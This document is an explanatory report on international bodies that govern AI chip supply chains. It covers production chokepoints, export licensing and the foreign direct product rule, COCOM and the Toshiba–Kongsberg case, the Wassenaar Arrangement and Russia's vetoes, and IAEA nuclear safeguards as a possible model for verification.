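# International organisations and the governance of AI chip supply chains

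## How AI chips are made and what there is to coordinate

An AI chip is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones, but no company or country can make them alone. Production passes through firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and at several steps only one, two or three firms in the world can do the work. That concentration gives governments leverage. The United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, and China has responded by limiting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. There are also joint measures, such as clubs of exporting states, trade agreements, a US-led coalition, talks at the United Nations and draft treaties, but only some are in force. No organisation yet inspects sites to check that states use AI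 chips as they have promised, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Whether one could depends first on who makes each part of the supply chain and how long others would need to learn to do the same.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the chips that supply about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei compete with it. Most of these firms own no chip factory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI hardware, Google sets the architecture of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while Broadcom, another American designer, works out the physical layout and places the manufacturing orders in Taiwan. Outside China, nearly every advanced design also uses software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, three suppliers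 whose main operations are in the United States.

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet machines, made by ASML, Nikon and Canon, can also print fine patterns if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs and the risk of faults. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the market for machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers.

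A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then runs the wafers through these machines. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC of Taiwan took 75 per cent of foundry revenue, according to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. Samsung of South Korea had 6 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5 per cent. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to take 44 per cent this year of a wider market that includes companies making chips for themselves. Neither figure isolates AI chips, where TSMC's share is higher still. TSMC does have some competition at the leading edge, where Intel and Samsung both brought out products from their newest "2-nanometre" processes before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

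A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Three firms share this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for the American firm Micron. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein used export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Either way, two South Korean companies provide more than four-fifths of the supply.

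Advanced packaging joins memory and processor dies by placing them side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM this way. TSMC leads in packaging too, with a process called CoWoS, and Zeng puts its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. Counterpoint Research reports that demand still exceeds supply.

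Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into racks, and most of the racks go to a handful of buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

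Every step depends on minerals, but their refining is concentrated in China. It refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how China has used its controls on critical minerals as leverage over the United States and Japan.

### Why chips look easier to govern than software

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that the steps depending on it stop if those suppliers refuse to sell. EUV lithography is the clearest example, because a foundry that cannot buy from ASML has no other supplier. HBM is a weaker chokepoint, because three companies in two countries sell it.

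*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies three properties that make computing hardware attractive to regulate. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to supply chips. Computing power can also be measured in operations per second, which roughly indicates what a buyer could do with it. A trained model is a file with none of these properties, and anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost.

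Outsiders can count AI chips fairly well. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from revenue and reported prices, and its model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15 per cent below the three million that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May 2026 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit). The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the latest twelve months account for about three-fifths of all computing power sold so far, so a rule that applied only to new chips would cover most of the stock within about a year.

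But a count of existing chips doesn't show where they are. Ansari points out that export controls work only if someone can confirm who uses a chip after the sale, detect when it is re-exported through a third country, and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves don't provide the means to do any of this.

### Whether the chokepoints will last

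Some analysts think control of the chip supply already gives less leverage than it did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread and that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms rather than more hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model at far lower prices than its American rivals despite limited access to chips.

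Chinese industry figures seem to support this view. Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips at home in 2025, while Nvidia's share of that market fell to 55 per cent from the 95 per cent it claimed before the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to go much further. According to Counterpoint Research, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had 10 per cent of the world market for ordinary working memory (DRAM) in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year before. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Investors, at least, expect each new American restriction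 to send more buyers to Chinese chip firms, whose shares rallied for this reason at the start of December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

But a company's share of the Chinese market does not measure how much computing power China can make, because both governments have partly closed that market to foreign chips. The best estimate comes from Epoch AI, which expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In H100 equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

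The shortage is mostly of memory. Epoch AI thinks about half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 depend on Huawei's remaining stock of Samsung HBM and on HBM it smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. That leaves about 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM. This last estimate may be too high, because Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but does not name the source.

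The chokepoints are weakening at different rates. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. The lithography chokepoint looks more durable. China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and without them SMIC will probably stay at a process equivalent to 5 nanometres while TSMC advances. Better algorithms are a real objection to chip controls, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, but they help the owners of 23 million H100 equivalents at least as much as the owners of fewer than one million. They undermine a policy meant to deny a capability permanently more than one meant to preserve a lead.

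This matters for any international body because such a body takes years to build. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside the chip, which could let inspectors verify how the chip is used, need 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, the supply chain may no longer be concentrated enough to make the scheme possible.

### How an export licence works

Governments currently influence AI chip supply chains mainly through export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed items abroad. SIPRI distinguishes these from sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to all destinations and are meant to stop dangerous goods from spreading, whereas sanctions target a particular state or buyer to change its behaviour. American chip controls have blurred this distinction because they apply most strictly to one country.

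Export licensing starts with a control list, which describes items in technical terms. The US list has one entry for chips above certain performance thresholds (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090). An exporter checks its product against the list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Shipping without a required licence is an offence.

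On its own, this would not cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a customer in China, because the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to foreign-made items that meet two conditions, and requires an American licence for them. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, and it must be going to a country, company or use that the rule names. Nearly all advanced chips meet the first condition, because advanced foundries everywhere rely on American design software and machines. The United States used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and in 2022 extended it to advanced AI chips for China as a whole. The rule therefore obliges foreign companies to follow American policy whether or not their own governments agree.

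The scope of the controls keeps changing. On 31 May 2026 the bureau extended its licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is located, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis. The administration had earlier relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip, and put a 25 per cent tariff on it. Such decisions can affect China's access to computing power more than years of factory building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

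### Four tasks that pull against each other

"Governing" the chip supply chain can mean restricting chips, tracking them, securing their supply or sharing access to them. A state may want all four, but pursuing one often makes another harder.

Keeping chips from certain users, or restricting, can endanger supply because the target may hold a chokepoint of its own. According to SIPRI, China's mineral controls began as a response to American technology restrictions. The controls disrupted civilian and military production well beyond the two countries.

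One proposal for tracking AI chips, the Chip Security Act before the US Congress, would require companies to verify that the chips remain in authorised places. Information collected through export controls can also show a supplier which buyers depend on it. According to SIPRI, China's export controls have given Beijing a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies, including European ones, rely on its products. A supplier with that knowledge can see where a cut-off would hurt, which makes supply less secure.

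Large buyers secure their supply against shortages by reserving output in advance. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and earned an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*). Universities and small countries cannot buy the memory that large customers have reserved.

Sharing access means making AI chips available to more users. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a workshop where experts worried that capital costs and export controls together shut smaller economies out. Opening sales to more countries also creates more routes for diversion, in which a lawfully exported item goes to a buyer or use that its licence forbids. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion in chips being smuggled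 into China through Malaysia.

### Kinds of body and the questions to ask of them

International bodies differ greatly in how much they can require of their members. In a supplier club, exporting states agree on a control list and each applies it through its own law. The four main clubs include the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list covers conventional arms and dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). The clubs are informal and have no inspectors. They work by consensus, so one objection defeats a proposal.

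A treaty with an inspectorate goes further, because its members accept obligations under international law and let an outside body check compliance through declarations, accounts and visits. Nuclear diplomats call this system safeguards. The European Union is a supranational law-maker. Its regulations apply directly in every member state and courts enforce them, although national authorities still issue the export licences. A non-binding regional framework, such as those of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), sets common aims and leaves each government to decide what to do about them. A forum for discussion, like many UN meetings, requires even less of its members, but it can include states that make no chips and would not be admitted to a suppliers' club.

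Five questions make these bodies comparable:

1. Who belongs? A body that wants to restrict or track chips needs the states whose firms hold the chokepoints. Taiwan is the awkward case, since it has TSMC but no seat at the UN or in most other international organisations.
2. What is covered? Rules for finished chips alone leave out HBM and lithography machines, and a buyer who rents computing power abroad imports nothing at all.
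3. How do decisions bind? Some take effect as law, others only when each government chooses to act, and under a consensus rule a single member can prevent the decision altogether.
4. Who checks? It may be an international inspector, a national licensing office, the exporter itself or nobody.
5. What does a member gain by staying, or lose by cheating? A government that refuses a licence costs its own firms a sale, and another country's firms may take it, a practice called backfilling. Members will put up with that loss only if they get something for it, such as secure supplies, access to technology or good reason to believe that their competitors are refusing the same customer.

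## Export control clubs, from COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Supplier clubs have coordinated controls on sensitive technology since the early Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, is the club that covers chips today. It replaced the smaller Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), whose members could block one another's sales. Wassenaar members cannot block sales and agree only on a list of items to control. Since 2022 Russia, which is a member, has kept several major proposals off that list, including some on chips and chipmaking machines.

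### How COCOM stopped a sale

The United States and its allies set up COCOM in 1949 to coordinate what they sold to the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and had no founding treaty. By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They made most of the advanced equipment that Soviet buyers wanted, although neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland stayed out.

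COCOM's members kept three lists, for arms, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and machine tools, and revised them by consensus. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc first applied to its own government. If that government favoured the sale, it usually had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could refuse. The United States could therefore block a computer sale that France supported. For less sensitive items, a government could decide alone and inform the other members.

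No court could enforce such a refusal, because COCOM was voluntary and informal. It held together partly because nearly all its members were military allies who expected to face Soviet forces in any war, so each could see the danger in what the others sold. The members also depended on the United States. According to the Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the United States threatened in the Battle Act of 1951 to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to any country that let controlled goods through to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe was then rebuilding with American money. The threat lost force as Europe and Japan grew richer, and by the 1980s the United States needed other ways to punish a breach.

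### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach began in October 1980, when the KGB told a Moscow executive of Wako, a Japanese firm specialising in trade with communist countries, that it wanted a robot to make propellers for large ships. Wako brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba, and the large trading house Itochu also took part.

COCOM's rules barred the sale to the Soviet Union of milling machines that can move along many axes at once. Cutting the complex curves of quieter submarine propellers takes such a machine, and quieter propellers make submarines harder to detect because navies find them by listening. Between December 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine nevertheless supplied eight of the machines, along with software, which went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Four could control nine axes simultaneously and four could control five. Kongsberg,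 a Norwegian arms maker, provided the numerical controllers, which are the computers that steer the cutting head.

The sellers knew that Japan would not license the real machines, so Wako's application described a large vertical lathe and included a signed contract for reassembling it abroad. Japan's trade ministry did not detect the forgery. COCOM never considered the sale because no government had asked it for an exception.

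The US government learned of the deal at the end of 1986 from Kazuo Kumagai, a Wako employee. A Pentagon investigation concluded that the machines had contributed to a recent and rapid quieting of Soviet attack submarines, and the Pentagon informed Japan in March 1987. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine's premises on 30 April and arrested two executives on 27 May, more than four years after the deliveries began.

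In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only two million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave the two executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The political consequences were much more severe. Toshiba's chairman and president had resigned in July 1987, although the criminal case concerned only the subsidiary and its staff. The United States restricted imports from the Toshiba group and imposed sanctions on Kongsberg. Members of Congress publicly smashed Toshiba radios with hammers, and Japan's trade minister travelled to Washington to apologise. Toshiba then lobbied Congress for two years to soften the penalties.

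The damage done by the sale is less certain. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who led the attack on Toshiba, said the sale had halved the range at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion, to make up the loss. But a list attributed to the Norwegian police shows more than a hundred Western machine tools with Kongsberg controllers going to the Soviet Union from 1974 onwards. Most came from West German, French and Italian makers, and three of the French machines had reached the same Leningrad shipyard for propeller work by 1976. Toshiba's nine-axis machines were the most capable on the list, but if the list is accurate, they were not the first to reach the shipyard. That makes Toshiba's contribution harder to separate from that of the other machines, and it suggests that far more restricted equipment got past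 COCOM's controls than the Toshiba scandal alone would indicate.

The veto applied only to sales that governments brought to the committee. COCOM had no inspectors to check that shipments matched their paperwork, and it could not punish firms. It relied on each member's licensing office to review exporters' paperwork and on each member's courts to set penalties. A false statement about the buyer can get a server containing AI chips past a licensing office today as easily as a false description got a milling machine past one in 1982.

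### A successor that included Russia

COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments wanted to open high-technology trade to Russia, and the 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and other weapons threats. They dissolved COCOM on 31 March 1994 but kept their restrictions in national law until the new body was ready. The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town, began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia.

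The purpose changed along with the membership. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Wassenaar moved away from COCOM's practice of targeting a particular group of adversaries. Its members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology anywhere, and later also aimed to prevent transfers to terrorists. A government that wants to keep AI chips from China to preserve a technological lead therefore has an aim that Wassenaar's members never adopted. It has to argue that the chip is dangerous enough to need a licence whatever the destination.

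### From a proposal to a licence

A chip or machine passes through five steps:

1. A member drafts an entry that describes the item by its technical properties. An Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs, examines the draft. The members consider whether buyers could get the item from non-members, whether governments could control its export in practice, whether the description is clear and objective, and whether another club already controls it.
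2. The plenary, which normally meets in Vienna once a year, adopts the entry if no member objects.
3. Each government writes the entry into its own law. Until then the decision is only a political commitment. The EU's common list took in the changes of 2024 on 15 November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing.
4. An exporter applies to its national authority, which approves or refuses the sale under its own policy.
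5. Governments report to each other. They exchange information about licences they have refused and, for some items, licences they have granted. For conventional arms, they also report deliveries to non-members every six months.

The Wassenaar list sorts goods into numbered categories, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. A letter then separates the goods themselves (A) from the equipment that makes them (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). An advanced chip belongs under 3A and a lithography machine under 3B. The United States wrote its own chip entries, 3A090 and 4A090, using the same numbering.

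No member can use this process to block another's sale. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to license a chipmaking machine and Japan receives an order for an equivalent one. Japan may learn of the Dutch refusal, but it can still approve its own sale. Under the founding rules, a government that approves the sale of an item the members class as sensitive should tell the others within 60 days if one of them has refused an equivalent sale in the past three years. The Dutch would then learn that a competitor had taken the order, but Japan would already have issued the licence, so the notice can discourage backfilling only through embarrassment.

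Any COCOM member could veto both additions to the control list and individual sales. Wassenaar kept only the veto over the list, so one member can still block a new control, but a member that wants stricter controls can't stop the others from selling.

### Which chip producers belong

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists all 42 members. Most countries that make chipmaking machines are members, but several that make, package or re-export chips are not.

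| State | Main part in the chip supply chain | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, machines, memory | Member |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Member |
| Japan | Machines and materials | Member |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, foundries | Member |
| Germany | Optics for lithography machines | Member |
| Taiwan | Leading foundry, advanced packaging | Outside |
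| China | Own chip industry, mineral refining | Outside |
| Singapore | Memory factories, re-export trade | Outside |
| Malaysia | Packaging and testing | Outside |
| Israel | Chip design, inspection equipment | Outside |

SIPRI reports that China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s, but that the application stalled because members worried about its record on proliferation, and that China's interest then faded. Admission requires consensus, and no state has joined since India in 2017. Russia has blocked Montenegro's admission, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. Taiwan would need the consent of Russia and 41 other governments, most of which do not recognise it as a state.

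Non-members can still use the list. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Wassenaar secretariat, called the control lists a "public good" and said that the Arrangement holds regular talks with 45 partner countries outside it. Many non-members copy the list into national law, often by adopting the EU's version, but they have no vote on new entries and receive no notices of refused licences.

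### What Russia has blocked

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block new entries on the control lists. Brockmann and Héau report that it blocked American proposals on quantum technology. When the Netherlands announced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in March 2023, the Dutch trade minister planned to propose them at Wassenaar too, but expected that Russia might block them. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a trade journal report, lists advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing semiconductors among the blocked technologies.

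Most of what outsiders know about these vetoes comes from Western officials, because the members negotiate in private, but the accounts are consistent. Russia also has little reason to agree to a stricter common list. Most other members already sanction it, so such a list would bring it no protection. WorldECR (2024) cites a Washington think tank's view that Russia values its seat for the status it gives and as a way to stop the Arrangement being turned against it.

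Since 2022, Russia has blocked controls on major new technologies, where Wassenaar members' strategic interests differ most, but the members have continued to make small changes. In 2023 they added controls on equipment used to produce certain electronic components and updated controls on high-performance electronics. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* therefore overstates the deadlock when it says that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022.

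The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 followed this pattern. The members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. They also revised their guidance to companies on organising export compliance. The chair's statement mentions no change on chips or chipmaking machines. South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The next plenary, which marks the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

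Another difficulty is that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and cut back their contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. The United States had led the Arrangement until recently and had proposed some of the entries that Russia blocked. Without American experts at the meetings, even an uncontroversial chip entry would be harder to draft.

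### Matching lists without a common decision

Like-minded members responded by putting the blocked entries into their own laws. The first chip measures came from a smaller group, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2023 they reached an informal understanding on chipmaking equipment and did not publish its terms. The Dutch and Japanese governments then introduced controls under their own laws.

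More governments adopted controls nationally in 2024. Spain had already listed quantum computers with more than 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and error rates below a set threshold. Britain and Canada introduced corresponding controls by the middle of the year, and other governments followed in late 2024 and 2025. The similarity surprised outside observers, but SIPRI notes that members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing at Wassenaar before adopting them nationally. They could use this shared work even though Russia could veto a collective decision.

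On 6 September 2024, the United States added an incentive for other governments to match its export controls. Its framework lets American exporters send specified items without an individual licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Wassenaar membership alone never guaranteed this easier access to American equipment. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Bangladeshi institute CFISS, describes it as a framework for a possible "Wassenaar minus one".

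SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, finds that the Russian veto led a growing number of states to adopt controls first discussed at Wassenaar. In November 2025, the EU put items blocked at Wassenaar on its common list for the first time. A further EU update in September 2026 includes chipmaking items. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update also includes commitments EU states had accepted within Wassenaar beyond its formal decisions. Some members may therefore be using the Arrangement to record commitments to one another that the full membership has not adopted.

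Matching lists are useful for controlling chips because a government can adopt them without belonging to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan, which is not a member, can copy an entry as readily as Japan, which is. But Hogan Lovells warns that the national lists of EU states may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, and a firm that sells from several countries has to check each one. Countries that copied the Wassenaar list also do not receive the extra entries automatically.

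Timing is a larger problem. Just Security describes how Chinese firms rushed to buy older Dutch lithography machines after the 2023 understanding, because the Netherlands did not require licences for those models until September 2024. The firms now use the machines to make more advanced chips. Later rules cannot recover machines already delivered, so a delay of a year and a half in one country weakened the controls of all three.

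### Is Wassenaar worth keeping?

The first argument for Wassenaar is its shared technical definitions. Two governments that want to control the same machine need to describe it in the same way, or exporters will redesign products and reroute orders to exploit the difference. The members have spent three decades developing such descriptions, which customs officers, companies and non-member governments use every day, mostly for goods unrelated to the chip dispute. SIPRI also argues that a list which applies to all destinations gives export controls a legitimacy that measures against one rival lack. States have more reason to enforce controls they see as a general security rule than controls they see as a tool of American trade policy.

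The matched quantum and semiconductor controls are good evidence that the Arrangement's technical talks still produce results when its plenary cannot. SIPRI notes that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support and that no state made a significant effort to dismantle the existing clubs in 2025. Members may find the clubs useful, but it is equally possible that they see no benefit in leaving a body that burdens them so little.

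The strongest argument against the Wassenaar Arrangement is that it is slow. Its plenary meets once a year, and the 2022 meeting, held after the pandemic, was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). SIPRI acknowledges that negotiating an entry can take a long time even without a Russian veto. States then have to update their national laws. The EU adopted the 2024 plenary's changes eleven months after the meeting. At the current rate of growth, the amount of AI computing power sold each quarter would more than double in that time. A threshold that covered only the most powerful chips at the start of that period could cover ordinary ones by the end, or miss a new design.

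The consensus rule also gives a veto to members with little stake in the outcome. Russia makes no leading AI chips and would lose no sales if Wassenaar listed them, but its vote counts as much as that of the Netherlands. WorldECR reports that in January 2024 American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it. Removing Russia looks impractical, because expulsion would need unanimity and Russia would not vote for its own removal.

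SIPRI suggests reviewing China's pending application to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. Membership might encourage China to bring its export controls, including those on minerals, closer to the common lists. But under the present rules it would also let China veto any new entry on chips. Governments that want to restrict China's access to computing power would be very unlikely to accept that, while governments mainly worried about weapons proliferation might accept it in return for closer alignment of China's controls.

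The two camps disagree less about Wassenaar's future than their language suggests. Just Security wants a smaller group of chip-producing states to supplement the Arrangement, and SIPRI wants to preserve the common lists that such a group would still need. Wassenaar can maintain a base list and host technical talks while other bodies set stricter rules for chips. Neither a reformed Wassenaar nor a set of matching lists provides COCOM's control over individual sales. If Russia left, the remaining 41 members could list every advanced lithography machine, but the Dutch government would still decide alone which of ASML's customers received one.

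## Nuclear and chemical treaties with inspectors

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors to check compliance with treaties, whereas COCOM and Wassenaar never sent anyone to check how buyers used the machines they bought. The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons stocks. Some people call for an "IAEA for AI", although the OPCW is the one used to dealing with thousands of private companies. Both bodies have exposed false declarations but struggled when a government stopped cooperating.

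### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

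In return, non-nuclear-weapon states get access to civilian technology. Under Article IV, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The five nuclear-weapon states also undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. Refusing inspection carries a commercial penalty, because Article III bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

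Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. The IAEA inspects only particular items and sites in those three countries, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. It also applies safeguards in Taiwan, which has no seat at the agency. An international organisation can therefore inspect a territory that most of its members do not recognise as a state, if the territory's authorities agree.

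The treaty's promise of disarmament has caused lasting resentment because all five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals. Disputes over particular conflicts have also made it harder for members to agree. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over language criticising Iran. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States in 2015. These failures do not release members from the treaty, which they extended indefinitely in 1995.

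### What inspectors count

Inspectors start from the state's own records. Each government must run a national accounting system that measures the nuclear material every plant receives, ships and holds, and must report the figures to the IAEA. It also supplies each plant's design, so that inspectors can choose where to measure and check that the building matches the drawings. During visits, inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of them and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes.

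At plants that handle powders or liquids, they also work out a balance for each accounting period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing and look like measurement error. The IAEA therefore adds seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. According to Georgia Tech, if someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, inspectors lose the chain of verification and cannot simply restore it later.

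The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and sets its detection goals accordingly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
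| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else a bomb needs. If it has, a government that seized its own plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the components before the next one. For the most dangerous materials, safeguards can deter theft and alert other states, but may not give them time to prevent a bomb.

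Inspectors check only a sample. According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA planned its sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted high assurance, and a 20 per cent chance where low assurance was enough. It also tried to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent, because staff have to investigate every false alarm.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification visits at over 1,300 sites in 190 states. A decade earlier, its safeguards department had about 850 people and applied more than 23,000 seals a year (IAEA, 2015). The system is cheap for what it covers. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which also pays for the agency's work on reactor safety, medicine and farming.

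### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked whether declared material was still where the state said it was. Iraq, an NPT member, passed those checks while running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors regularly visited, but in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them far wider powers.

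The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, named for its plan to finish the reforms in two years. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers but needed new legal authority for others, so in May 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol declares its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can ask to visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal traces of undeclared work.

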